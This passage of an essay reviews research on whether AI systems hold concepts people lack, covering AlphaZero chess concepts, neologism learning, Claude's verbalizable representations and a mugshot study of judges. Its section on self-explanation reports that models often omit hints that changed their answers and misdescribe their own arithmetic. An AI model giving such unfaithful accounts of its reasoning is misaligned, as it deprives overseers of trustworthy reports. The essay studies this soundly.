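|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 2) | (1, 3) | (2, −1) |
| 2 | (4, 1) | (2, 0) | (2, 1) |
| 3 | (5, 4) | (4, 4) | (1, 0) |

The vector has to score at least 1 on every difference:

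2v₁ − v₂ ≥ 1

2v₁ + v₂ ≥ 1

v₁ ≥ 1

The vector (1, 0.5) meets all three conditions, and the sum to minimise is 1.5. The vector (1, 0) also meets them, and its sum is 1, the lowest possible because v₁ must be at least 1. The concept is therefore (1, 0), which gives the second activation no weight. This vector can be used to find the concept in other positions. If the better line in a new position gives (6, 2) and the worse one (3, 5), their scores are 6 and 3, so the position is another example of the concept, which Schut and colleagues call a prototype.

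The researchers checked the method on concepts that people had already labelled. On positions the method had not used, the conditions held 99% of the time for the presence of particular pieces, 92% for strategic themes from a set of chess exercises, and 76% for Stockfish's concepts. When they added the vector for a strategic theme to AlphaZero's activations, the network solved more exercises on that theme. This is better evidence than a probe provides, because it shows that the vector affects the choice of move.

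### Testing for teachability and novelty

Many of the vectors represented familiar concepts or fitted only one position, so Schut and colleagues filtered them twice.

The first filter tested whether another program could learn the concept. For the student, the researchers used the latest partly trained version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished version in fewer than 20% of the concept's prototypes. They trained it to imitate the finished version's move probabilities on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. It improved much more than a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Fifty passes through a small set of prototypes improved its play on the concept as much as 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary self-play.

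This stage removed 97.6% of the vectors. Schut and colleagues attribute this to their rule for choosing the student, so we cannot infer from the figure how many of the rejected concepts were impossible to teach.

The second filter compared AlphaZero's games with human ones. The researchers ran 17,184 positions from each set through the network and counted the independent directions the activations covered. At the layer they mainly studied, AlphaZero's games covered 8,269 directions and human games 7,857, about 5% fewer. The human positions were slightly more varied as inputs, so input variety does not explain the difference.

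They then reduced each set of activations to a list of basic directions and tried to rebuild each concept vector from the first k directions on each list:

novelty = squared error using human games − squared error using AlphaZero's games

Suppose the concept is (3, 4) and k is 1. If the main direction in human games is (1, 0), the closest approximation is (3, 0), which has a squared error of 16. If the main direction in AlphaZero's games is (0, 1), the closest approximation is (0, 4), which has a squared error of 9. The novelty score is the difference, 7, so the direction from AlphaZero's games fits the concept better. Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if its score was positive for every k they tried, which removed another 27.1%. Fewer than 2% of the original vectors remained.

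### Four grandmasters

The preprint thanks the four players who took part: Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. All have held a world title of some kind, and Gukesh became world champion in 2024, after the study. It had three phases:

1. Each player chose a move in four puzzles for each of three or four concepts.
2. The players saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's move and the main lines it had calculated.
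3. They chose moves in new puzzles on the same concepts.

Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The scores are anonymous:

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together the players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 (25%) to 24 out of 51 (47%). Of the 13 concepts tested, they improved on eight, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

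The players mostly admired AlphaZero's ideas, calling them "clever" and "very nice", and one said that a bishop move was "something new". But they sometimes disagreed with it. In one puzzle, AlphaZero played a pawn move that led straight to a draw. The grandmaster called this "practically definitely a wrong move", because other moves also held the draw and gave the opponent chances to go wrong. "An engine doesn't understand the concept of practical play," the player added. The grandmaster had a useful concept that AlphaZero lacked, because AlphaZero had learned by playing an opponent exactly as strong as itself.

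### One concept on the board

The concept that Schut and colleagues describe most fully involves quiet moves that prepare an unusual sacrifice. In one puzzle, the grandmaster put White's bishop on e3, a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero put it on g5 first. Black can drive it away by pushing a pawn from h7 to h6, and the bishop then goes to e3. The position is the same as after the grandmaster's move, except that Black's pawn is on h6.

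That pawn shelters Black's king, and moving it to h6 allows White to give up the queen for only a knight and a bishop a few moves later. On the usual scale, the queen is worth nine points and the other two pieces six in total. Players normally sacrifice a queen only for an immediate attack, but here White goes on bringing out pieces. White is better with the pawn on h6, but would be losing if it were still on h7.

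In another puzzle on the same concept, AlphaZero made a modest queen move that kept a black knight off a strong square. The move also prepared a push of the pawn in front of White's king. Such a push normally exposes the king, but here it let White open lines and attack. The grandmaster called the plan "not natural".

This player solved none of the four puzzles on the concept before seeing AlphaZero's lines and two of the four new ones afterwards. In one of those two, the player found a bishop move that forced a black rook into passive defence before White started play on the other side of the board.

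The idea these positions share is not obvious, as Schut and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest that the plans improve the player's own pieces, restrict the opponent's and exploit tactical weaknesses, but much of good chess fits that description. They also compared the vector with those of known concepts and found strong links to two of them, controlling space and recapturing pieces. Anyone can apply the knot theorists' natural slope to a new knot because it is a formula, but deciding whether a new chess position belongs to this concept still requires AlphaZero and the vector.

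### Did the players learn the concepts?

*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess site Lichess, offers another explanation for the missed moves. Grandmasters often know the relevant idea but overlook a critical move several steps ahead, because they cannot calculate as far as AlphaZero. The bishop puzzle supports this. Provoking a pawn move to weaken a king is an old idea, but seeing that it works here requires precise calculation of a queen sacrifice. Weaker calculation explains why the players missed moves at first, but not why they did better later, since studying a dozen puzzles does little to improve anyone's calculation.

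After seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions, the grandmasters may instead have started to favour quiet, surprising moves over natural ones, whatever the concept. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but think that such experienced players would be less affected because they already look for surprising moves. Practice with the format could also have helped.

A control group would have separated these effects. Half the players could have studied AlphaZero's solutions to puzzles on unrelated concepts before taking the same final test. Schut and colleagues made essentially this comparison with the student networks, but not with people. The comparison with the networks is the best evidence that the vectors represent something specific.

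Another problem is that the scores measure agreement with AlphaZero. A player who chose a practical winning attempt over a forced draw got no credit. In at least one puzzle several moves were equally good, which Schut and colleagues count as a failure of their selection method. Some of the improvement could therefore come from players learning which of several good moves AlphaZero tends to choose. But the scores may also understate what players learned, because some mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then rejected it.

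The numbers are also small. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error (the likely size of the chance error) of 0.12. That standard error looks too low. Scores rose for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two, which requires a standard error of at least about 0.3. The gain is therefore less than three standard errors above zero, not seven. If improvement and decline were equally likely, at least eight of the ten scores that changed would rise about one time in 18. Random allocation of puzzles prevents systematic differences in difficulty between the phases, but with only four puzzles per concept in each phase, one lucky set can affect the result a lot.

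Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, which seems right, and say that a larger study is needed. The players probably learned something from AlphaZero, but it is unclear how much of what they learned was specific to the concepts.

### New, or just rare in human games?

The novelty filter compares a concept with a sample of moves that people played, which is narrower than what people know. Grandmasters understand many ideas that they avoid because the ideas take too long to calculate or leave the king exposed if anything goes wrong. Schut and colleagues explain some of AlphaZero's style by such practical differences. AlphaZero doesn't get tired, does not favour quicker wins and chooses moves as if its opponent will play perfectly. An idea could pass the filter because it is impractical for humans, even if every strong player would recognise it.

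One grandmaster's comment offers some support for this. In one puzzle, the player wanted to sacrifice a bishop, but AlphaZero made a quiet pawn move. After seeing the solution, the player called it technically strong but still within the human perspective. A better test of novelty would be to give annotated games and chess manuals to experts who had not seen AlphaZero's lines, and ask them to find earlier examples of each concept.

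Schut and colleagues reply that a concept can resemble familiar ones and still be new if it applies them in kinds of position where players would not have thought to use them. That is reasonable, but it makes the claim more modest. They use "superhuman knowledge" to cover both knowledge that people lack and new ways of reasoning with what people already know, and their examples fit the second better. They add that any description in ordinary words will sound like existing concepts, and that a truly novel concept may need a new term.

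The teachability filter favours concepts that a network can learn from a small set of examples. A concept that takes thousands of examples to learn, or that works only in combination with several others, would be more likely to fail. The method also looks for a single concept behind each plan, and only for concepts that correspond to a linear direction in the activations. The study may therefore have excluded AlphaZero's strangest concepts before the grandmasters saw any puzzles, which limits what we can conclude from it about machine concepts in general.

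Some strange concepts could also have got through, because the student was an earlier version of AlphaZero, and what is easy for it may be hard for a person. One of the concepts on which a grandmaster did worse after the lesson involved giving up material to gain space. The player found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson but rejected AlphaZero's move in another puzzle afterwards. More examples might have helped, or people might be unable to use the concept in a game. The study suggests that people can learn some of what AlphaZero discovered late in training. Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher wondered whether machines have concepts that human minds could never form. The study cannot settle that question, because its method selects against such concepts.

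### Other programs, and explanations in words

Other researchers have adapted parts of the method to programs that outsiders can examine. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) extends it to Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, and comes with public code. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) returns to Stockfish's concepts but measures how the moves favoured at each layer of Leela would change them. This avoids one weakness of probes, which show only what the layers contain, not what they favour.

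In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) applied the sparse vectors and two other methods to a network that plays at grandmaster level without search. They looked for six human concepts, such as a knight on a secure advanced square. Accuracy in detecting the concepts reached about 85% in the early layers but was typically only 50–65% by layer 15 of 18. It also fell, usually by about 10 percentage points, when they applied vectors fitted on ordinary chess to Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting positions.

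The results of Lomasov and colleagues do not fully support their conclusion that the deeper layers drift towards "alien representations". In some deep layers, the methods did little better than the 50% expected from guessing, but failing to find a human concept does not show that a machine concept is there. As McGrath and colleagues suggested for AlphaZero, the late layers may simply be used to choose a move. The Chess960 result is more informative because it suggests that the network's representation of "secure knight" depends partly on the positions that arise in ordinary games.

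None of this gives players a concept in words. In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) try to do so by having language models explain why one move is better than another. They score each explanation by how well its motif, or recurring pattern, carries over to new positions. Leading models did surprisingly badly when simply asked for an explanation, and often described surface details of the board. Having the models look for properties that appear after one move but not the other nearly tripled the average score. The same method found useful concepts in Go, draughts and shogi (Japanese chess). The scoring is automatic, so a high score does not yet show that reading the explanation would help a player find better moves.

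## Language models: new words for what a model represents

AlphaZero cannot describe its own vectors, so the grandmasters had to work out each concept from examples. A language model also computes activation vectors, but it can write English, so researchers can ask it what one of its vectors means and then test the answer.

Alvarado and Humphreys (2017), in *Big Data, Thick Mediation, and Representational Opacity*, suggested that some machine representations match no familiar linguistic concept. In a passage that Ratti quotes, they ask "whether some of those representations are permanently unknowable". According to Ratti, Humphreys later gave two reasons why a network's representations are hard to read. They are implicit, so somebody has to infer what a pattern stands for, and often nobody knows how. They are also distributed, so many units together represent one feature and each unit helps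 represent many.

Both reasons concern how a network stores something, and neither shows that the content is unfamiliar. Even an unbroken cipher can hide an ordinary message, such as a shopping list. Ratti replies to Humphreys that people still choose a system's problem, data and measure of success, however opaque its internal patterns are. That is a fair answer to the fear that scientists will lose control, but it doesn't settle what the patterns represent.

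### Why existing words might not be enough

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Google DeepMind researchers Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that people need new words to talk about what models represent. They picture machine concepts and human concepts as two overlapping sets, and expect that even concepts in the overlap would differ on close inspection.

Their example is a single unit that OpenAI found in a language model in 2017. Its activation tracked whether a text was positive or negative, so people called it the "sentiment neuron". That name makes it easy to assume that the unit responds to what people mean by sentiment. A new word would remind them that what it responds to may differ from sentiment in ways nobody has looked for.

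New words also help people describe a model at the right level of detail. A full list of weights is too detailed to be useful, and a test score leaves out too much. A word like "doomscrolling" is specific enough to be informative but applies to many situations, and people can combine it with other words in a sentence.

Hewitt and colleagues assume that human and machine concepts differ, so their argument is not evidence that they do. They cite the chess study as showing that AlphaZero's concepts were alien but learnable, which is more than that small study can show. They also accept that ordinary language may be able to describe any concept if the description is long enough. They object that long descriptions are clumsy, as if people had to explain what a house is whenever they mentioned one. This is a much milder problem than the one Alvarado and Humphreys raised, because a concept that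 takes a paragraph to explain can still be known.

### Teaching a model a new word

A language model has a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token in its vocabulary. When a token appears in a prompt, its embedding goes into the first layer. Neologism learning adds one new token and trains only its embedding, e.

Researchers put the new word into ordinary requests, such as "Give me a recipe for tiramisu. Give me a ~ answer", where ~ stands for the new word. They pair each request with an answer that shows the behaviour they want and one that does not. Gradient descent then adjusts e:

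choose e to minimise the average of L(request, wanted answer, unwanted answer)

The error L falls as the wanted answer becomes more probable compared with the unwanted one. The model's other weights stay fixed, so it behaves exactly as before whenever the new word is absent, and training the new word can't give the model abilities it didn't already have.

Hewitt and colleagues first tried the method on answer length. They asked Gemma, one of Google's open models, to ensure that its answers fell within a range such as 600 to 1,000 words. None of its answers to the test questions did. When they replaced "ensure" with a trained word, many more answers fell within the requested range.

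The second experiment was about variety. Gemma had to guess a number from 1 to 9, with repeated attempts. If the guesses were random, the chance of finding the number within n attempts would be

1 − (8/9)ⁿ

This gives a 69% chance of finding the answer within 10 guesses and over 99% within 40. But Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so its chance was only about 20% even after 100 guesses, close to the 2 in 9 chance that the answer was one of those two numbers. The researchers trained a new word on sets of differing answers from Gemini, a larger Google model. Adding the word to the prompt made Gemma's guesses much more varied.

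Length and variety are human concepts, so in these experiments people taught a model rather than learning from it. A third experiment tried to learn a concept from the model. Gemma scored several of its own answers to each question, and the researchers trained a new word on the contrast between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers. They then used the word to ask for answers that were "extremely" good or "extremely not" good by Gemma's standard. Gemma gave the "extremely" good answers an average score of 3.8 out of 5 and the "extremely not" good answers 3.2. When asked for an extremely good tiramisu recipe, Gemma used gushing language. It refused the opposite request on safety grounds.

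The new word worked with "not", which is impressive because the two had never appeared together in training. But people learned from the result only that Gemma tends to rate effusive answers highly and refusals badly, which they could say in ordinary English.

### Asking the model what the word means

In a follow-up paper, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained words for seven simple kinds of answer in a small version of Gemma, using 2,100 examples for each. They then asked the model what the words meant, though they had not trained it on descriptions of them. They had trained one word on wrong answers, and the model wrote that the answers belonging to that word showed "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt".

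A model can easily make up such a description, so Hewitt and colleagues tested the descriptions by using them in place of the new word. They call this plug-in evaluation, and measure how far the description moves the model from its normal behaviour towards the training examples:

share of gap closed = (score with description − normal score) / (score of examples − normal score)

| Trained on | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
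|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The long descriptions did nearly as well as the trained words, but Gemma did not write them alone. Gemma answered twelve questions about each word, and the larger Gemini model turned the answers into an instruction. Gemini could have used the style of Gemma's answers as well as their content. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this happened with the "like" word, because Gemma may have used "like" more often in its answers without ever stating that it did.

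A high score also shows only that a description works as an instruction. The description for wrong answers was an instruction to reply with random words, cut sentences short and make spelling mistakes. Anyone who followed it would give wrong answers, but the training examples may have been wrong in different ways.

### A "lack" answer

The most surprising description came from an informal early experiment. The researchers had trained a word on single-sentence answers, and Gemma listed "lack" among its synonyms. They took this for a failure until they asked Gemma for "a lack answer". The average length of its answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The training examples averaged 1.2 sentences, so "lack" closed about 65% of the gap:

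(15.8 − 42.9) / (1.2 − 42.9) = 0.65

The word also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, where it cut the median answer from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms because people find them odd or unrelated, but they affect models consistently.

*Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a blog post about both papers, adds that asking Gemma for a single-sentence answer does not produce the same clipped tone. "Lack" therefore described the training examples better than the researchers' label did. But the model had attached an unexpected word to a familiar concept, for which English already has words such as "terse" and "curt".

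The same is true of a stranger result that Hewitt and colleagues mention. Cloud and colleagues found in 2025 that text with no apparent meaning could pass traits from one model to another of the same family. In their best-known example, a model instructed to love owls wrote lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those lists named owls as its favourite animal more often. People cannot see the preference in the numbers, but liking owls is a concept they already understand.

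Some of the other odd synonyms may be left over from the embeddings used to start training. In the main experiments, the researchers started the three words about length from the embedding for "accurate" and the other four from the embedding for "single". Gemma's synonyms for the short-answer word included "exact", "precise" and "accurate" itself, and its synonyms for the "like" word included "solitary", "lone" and "single". The starting point can't explain all the synonyms, though, because the word for long answers also started from "accurate", and its synonyms included "lengthy" and "extensive".

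It is also unclear how many of these synonyms are machine-only. A person who is asked for a precise answer might well keep it short. The researchers could test this by giving people the same requests and measuring their answers.

### Reasons to expect shared concepts

Language models learn by predicting text that people wrote, which is hard to do well without learning the distinctions people make. AlphaZero developed some human chess concepts without seeing any human games, so a model trained on human writing should share many more human concepts.

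Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim discuss a stronger version of this view, that larger models will eventually close the gap with human concepts altogether. They reply that one meaningless word in a prompt can still change a model's answer drastically, in ways nobody can explain. This is good evidence that some gap remains. They also expect the gap to widen as machines become better than people at more tasks. That prediction is less convincing, because a machine can outperform people by searching faster or remembering more, without any new concepts.

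Different models may also be converging on similar representations. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh and colleagues compared which items different models place close together. More capable language models agreed more with models trained on images. But the agreement only reached about 0.16 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, and the researchers left open whether that is high. The transfer of "lack" from Gemma to Gemini is weaker evidence, since Google trained both models.

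Even perfect agreement between models would not show that they share human concepts, because many models could arrive at the same useful grouping before any person noticed it. Agreement would make such a grouping easier to believe in, since the grouping would be less likely to be an accident of one training run.

### The part of a model that it can put into words

Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic have since tried to measure how much of its internal activity a model can report. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), they looked for directions in activation space that make a particular word more likely to appear, immediately or later in the text.

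They took the activation vector h at a middle layer and measured how small changes in it affected the final layer. Averaging over many positions in 1,000 texts gave a table of numbers, J. The model already has another table, U, which turns the final layer into a score for every word in its vocabulary. Apart from a rescaling step, the method multiplies these together:

word scores = U × J × h

The highest-scoring words are the ones h tends to make the model write. The averaging picks out what the model could write in many contexts, rather than what it is about to write in one.

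For instance, the researchers gave Claude a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. "Spider" scored highly in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the sentence nor the answer. When they replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Similar swaps on 50 two-step questions produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5, so these directions help produce the model's answers.

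The researchers then split the vectors for various concepts into a part made from these word directions and a remainder. The first part accounted for only 6–7% of the variation. They asked the model to pick an item from a category, such as sports, and replaced one part of the vector with the same part of a different item's vector. Replacing the word-direction part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder.

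Most of what happens inside the model is therefore hard for it to report, including some activity that concerns ordinary things. The researchers showed Claude a passage in Spanish and swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Claude then named the language as French, and when they asked for a famous author in that language, it answered Victor Hugo. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, so it was evidently using information about the language that the swap had not changed.

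Line length gave a similar result. Claude could break lines at about the right width without any number appearing among the high-scoring words. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared and Claude answered correctly. The same information can therefore be reportable in one task but not in another. Gurnee and colleagues also found that features outside the reportable part mostly concerned grammar and bookkeeping. So a model's inability to report something is poor evidence that people have no concept for it.

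The method would also be bad at finding a concept that people lack. It has one direction for each token in the vocabulary, so even "prompt injection", a familiar kind of attack on AI systems, shows up as two separate words. Some of the word lists make no sense to the researchers, who cannot tell whether these are noise, concepts without a one-token name or something they are failing to recognise. If Claude has a concept unknown to people, one of those lists could easily represent it.

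Outsiders can't examine Claude's weights, but Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) says the company has released code for the method and helped set up a demonstration on open models. The name "global workspace" comes from a theory of how information becomes consciously accessible in the brain. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude has experiences.

### Can a model explain its own reasoning?

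Models can sometimes report what is going on inside them. In another of the Claude experiments, researchers added the direction for a word such as "lightning" while the model was processing a question. They then started its reply with a claim to have detected an implanted thought, and in most trials Claude named the right word. This shows that Claude could identify the added concept, but not that it would have noticed the concept without the prompting.

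Models' explanations of their own reasoning are less reliable. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how an earlier Claude model added 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. When they asked the model how it had got 95, it described the standard school method of carrying the one, which is correct but not what they had found inside the model.

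In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues, also at Anthropic, gave models multiple-choice questions with hints about the answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 about 39%. Both are now old, so these figures may not apply to current models.

Written reasoning is probably more trustworthy when the model needs it to get the answer. Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the strongest word directions while Claude solved school mathematics problems. Its performance fell much less when it wrote out the steps than when it answered directly, which suggests that it relied partly on the written steps to reach its answers.

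An advantage of plug-in evaluation is that it doesn't require anyone to trust the model's statements. But it tests how a description affects the model's answers, and a correct method for getting an answer may differ from the one the model used, as the example of adding 36 and 59 shows.

### What a convincing case would need

An experiment by Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues provides the best candidate for an unfamiliar concept in this research, though it gets little attention. They trained a new word on answers that Gemini rated as more probable than a reference answer. We can describe in English how to calculate this property, but probably no one could recognise it by reading the answers. With the new word, the model produced such answers 67% of the time, compared with 28% when its prompt contained five examples instead.

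The concept may still be less strange than it looks. The researchers trained this word together with one for short answers and one for answers containing numbers, and they suspect that the model learned part of the word's meaning from answers that were both short and probable. The rest of the meaning could be equally familiar, such as plain phrasing. Nobody has yet shown people a set of these answers and asked them to find the pattern.

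Neologism learning could provide a proper test. Researchers would start with pairs of answers that a model reliably tells apart but experts cannot, and train a word on the difference. The word should work on new questions, and preferably a different model should also learn the same distinction. These checks would help rule out accidents such as the shortcuts Ratti describes, where a network sorts medical images by non-medical information in the picture. Specialists would then search the relevant human knowledge for an existing equivalent.

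Finally, people would take a test like the grandmasters', but with a control group. If those who had studied the concept did better on new examples than the control group, they would have learned something from the model, whether or not they could name it. None of the studies discussed here has done this, and none has shown that a language model has a concept humans lack.

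## Mugshots and judges: turning a prediction into a named hypothesis

Economists have already run something close to the test proposed for language models, using faces instead of text. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, trained a network to predict which defendants a judge would jail, and found that it could do so partly from the defendant's photograph. They then paid members of the public to work out what in the photograph mattered. The public's answers were "well-groomed" and "heavy-faced", features that anyone can look for in a new photograph without the network.

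Ludwig and Mullainathan think science is lopsided because researchers test ideas with formal methods but come up with them by intuition, in ways nobody else can repeat. In the terms used earlier, the pair wanted a method for discovery and left justification for later experiments.

### What a photograph predicts

In the United States, a judge usually decides within a day or two of an arrest whether the defendant will wait for trial in jail or at home. The wait is often two to four months. By law, the decision should depend on the risk that the defendant will flee or be arrested again.

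The study covers Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, which includes Charlotte and where the sheriff posts mugshots online. Ludwig and Mullainathan collected data on 81,166 arrests from 2017 to early 2020, along with court decisions and criminal records, and could use about 51,000 of the arrests. They set aside 19,009 cases until a journal had accepted the paper, and their main findings held up in those cases. Judges jailed about 23% of the defendants in the sample used for the main results.

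One model predicted the decision from the defendant's age, sex, current charge and prior record. A second, a neural network, saw only the pixels of the mugshot. The researchers scored the models by taking a random jailed defendant and a random released one, and asking how often the model gave the jailed one the higher risk. Guessing scores 0.5. The two models combined scored 0.780 and the photograph alone 0.625, so the photograph's share of the predictable signal was

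(0.625 − 0.5) / (0.780 − 0.5) = 44.6%

Measured by the share of variation explained, the photograph accounted for 0.03 of a total of 0.11, or about 27%. The total is low because judges' decisions are hard to predict from anything. Both percentages describe how well the photograph predicts alone. It adds less than that to the file, because a face also shows a person's sex and rough age, which the file already records. The effect is still large. The network ranked defendants by how risky their faces looked, and judges jailed the riskiest-looking quarter 20.4 percentage points more often than the safest-looking quarter. The gap between people arrested for violent and non-violent crimes was only 4.8 points.

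### Checking what people already knew

The network might simply have rediscovered known biases. Sex alone accounted for about 20% of the variation in its predictions. Ludwig and Mullainathan therefore had people rate the photographs for skin tone and for four qualities that psychologists had already linked to how we judge faces: attractiveness, competence, dominance and trustworthiness.

Any such list could leave out something people notice, so the researchers showed volunteers pairs of real mugshots, matched for sex, race and age, and paid them for guessing correctly which defendant the judge had jailed. Even with feedback, the volunteers were right only 51.4% of the time. The listed factors and the volunteers' guesses together explained 22% of the variation in the network's predictions. After the researchers controlled for them, the predictions tracked judges' decisions almost as closely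 as before.

However, the main results do not control for the charge. The only charge the researchers report controlling for is arrest for drugs, in an appendix. This gap matters because judges are supposed to consider the charge, and it could easily affect how someone looks in a mugshot. For example, a person arrested after a fight is likely to look dishevelled.

### From pixels to pairs of faces

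Reading the network's weights would not have shown which facial features its predictions depended on. A common alternative is a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that matter most to a prediction. Ludwig and Mullainathan tried one on a network that predicted age. The map highlighted almost the whole face and could not show how the face would have to change to look older.

Comparing real photographs is not much better, because any two people differ in many ways that have nothing to do with the judge's decision. The researchers needed pairs of faces that were nearly identical except in their predicted risk, so they made them with a generative adversarial network, which is two networks trained against each other. A generator, G, turns a list of numbers, z, into an image, while a second network is trained to distinguish the generated images from real mugshots. The generator improves until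 its images look like mugshots, and similar lists then produce similar faces.

To raise a face's predicted risk, m, the program repeatedly shifts the list a little:

new z = old z + η × ∂m(G(z))/∂z

Ludwig and Mullainathan use a method they call morphing, which changes the face while the model's weights stay fixed, unlike in training. Changing the pixels directly would also raise the prediction, but the image would no longer look like a face. In one example, they morphed the same artificial man's face in both directions, producing predicted chances of jail ranging from 13% to 41%.

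They first tried the procedure on age, where they knew the right answer. Volunteers picked the older face in 97.8% of pairs, and most of their descriptions mentioned age or hair colour.

### Two names

The researchers then showed 54 people pairs of faces morphed for detention risk, without saying what differed. These volunteers also received feedback and were paid for correct answers. They started close to chance but reached 67% after 30 pairs, so they were learning something they could not learn from real mugshots. When asked to describe the difference, nearly 40% mentioned grooming, using words such as "shaved", "cleaner" and "scruffy".

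To test whether the network's predictions were related to grooming, 343 other people rated more than 32,000 real mugshots on a nine-point scale from badly to well groomed. Defendants with higher ratings had lower predicted risk.

To find a second feature, the researchers had to keep the network from finding grooming again. They paired each jailed defendant with a released one who was equally well groomed and had a similar skin tone, and trained a new network on these pairs. Since grooming and skin tone no longer separated the two groups, the network had to rely on something else. About 22% of the people who saw the new morphs described a wider, rounder or heavier face, and judges were more lenient towards people with such faces.

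| | Well-groomed | Heavy-faced |
|---|---|---|
| Share of volunteers who named it | nearly 40% | about 22% |
| Variation in the network's predictions explained | 2.5% | 3.8% |
| Variation in judges' decisions explained | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Gap in jailing rate between lowest and highest quarter | 5.5 points | 7 points |

Together the two features explain 6% of the variation in the network's predictions. Adding them to the factors already known raises the share explained from 22% to 27%. Nearly three-quarters of the variation remains unexplained, though some of it may be noise. Ludwig and Mullainathan say that repeating the cycle could reveal more features, but they stopped at two because they wanted to show that the method works.

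The evidence is stronger for heavy faces, the feature fewer people noticed, than for grooming. After controlling for the other facial ratings and the human guesses, the link between grooming and judges' actual decisions falls by about half and is only borderline significant. The link for heavy faces hardly changes.

### Did the names come from the model?

People shown a face that the network rates as more likely to go to jail might say "scruffy" regardless of what the network had learned, because that is how they picture a criminal. Ludwig and Mullainathan compare this danger to the Rorschach test, in which people see their own ideas in an inkblot. To guard against it, they had outsiders name the features, looked for agreement among them, and had other outsiders rate real photographs.

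Agreement on a name would not be enough by itself, since people share stereotypes. The ratings are stronger evidence, because ratings of an unrelated feature would not have matched the network's predictions. The trial with age also helps, since those volunteers saw faces from the same generator and mostly talked about age. But a stereotype can be correct, and a familiar one comes to mind more easily than an unfamiliar pattern that matters just as much, so the method probably finds the features that people are most ready to see.

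The generator could also distort the results. If it tended to add stubble whenever it changed a jawline, volunteers might name the stubble. The check against real photographs would probably catch this kind of error. No similar check exists for features the generator cannot draw, and Ludwig and Mullainathan accept that morphing will miss them. They also noticed that some pairs in the second set still differed slightly in grooming.

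The correlation between two people's scores for how well groomed the same defendant was is only 0.14. The researchers averaged about 11 scores per photograph in the sample used for their main results, which removes much of the noise. Random disagreement also tends to weaken the measured relationship, so the true one may be stronger. But if people apply the term "well groomed" so differently, one person cannot classify a photograph very reliably.

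### Old words, new link

This is still the clearest case so far of people turning an opaque prediction into an idea that others can test. A researcher in another county needs only photographs and a group of raters to test whether well-groomed defendants are released more often, whereas deciding whether a new chess position fits one of AlphaZero's concepts requires the program and the concept's vector.

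"Well-groomed" and "heavy-faced" are ordinary descriptions that people used to sort faces long before this study, so neither is a novel concept by the definition used here. At most, the new contribution is the claim that these features are related to whom judges jail. Ludwig and Mullainathan acknowledge that their procedure cannot produce a wholly new concept, because somebody has to recognise the difference and put it into words. If a pattern had no name, the results would show volunteers disagreeing or having nothing to say.

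The link between grooming and judges' decisions may be less new than the one for heavy faces, since lawyers have long told clients to look neat in court. To see whether professionals already knew about these links, the researchers asked 15 staff at a public defender's office and a legal aid society how judges decide whom to jail. Nobody mentioned appearance, apart from race. After looking at mugshots and guessing whom the judge had jailed, a few mentioned grooming and one mentioned something like a heavy face.

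These professionals guessed much better than the public. Over 360 forecasts, their guesses explained about as much of the judges' decisions as the network's predictions did, and the two combined explained about twice as much. So the professionals' guesses and the network's predictions drew on largely different information in the faces. The sample was only fifteen people, all from one side of the courtroom, but the result suggests another use for the method. The professionals' knowledge is opaque too, and researchers could train a network on their guesses and morph faces to find out what they notice.

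### Would a shave keep someone out of jail?

The link between grooming and release may reflect defendants' money rather than an effect of grooming itself. The study counts defendants as released if the judge let them go without bail or if they paid their bail within three days, so those who could not raise the money count as jailed. Poorer defendants may also look less well groomed. Ludwig and Mullainathan had people rate the photographs for signs of poverty and mental illness, and grooming and the other facial feature they identified still mattered after they controlled for these ratings. But strangers cannot reliably judge from a photograph whether someone's family can pay $2,000.

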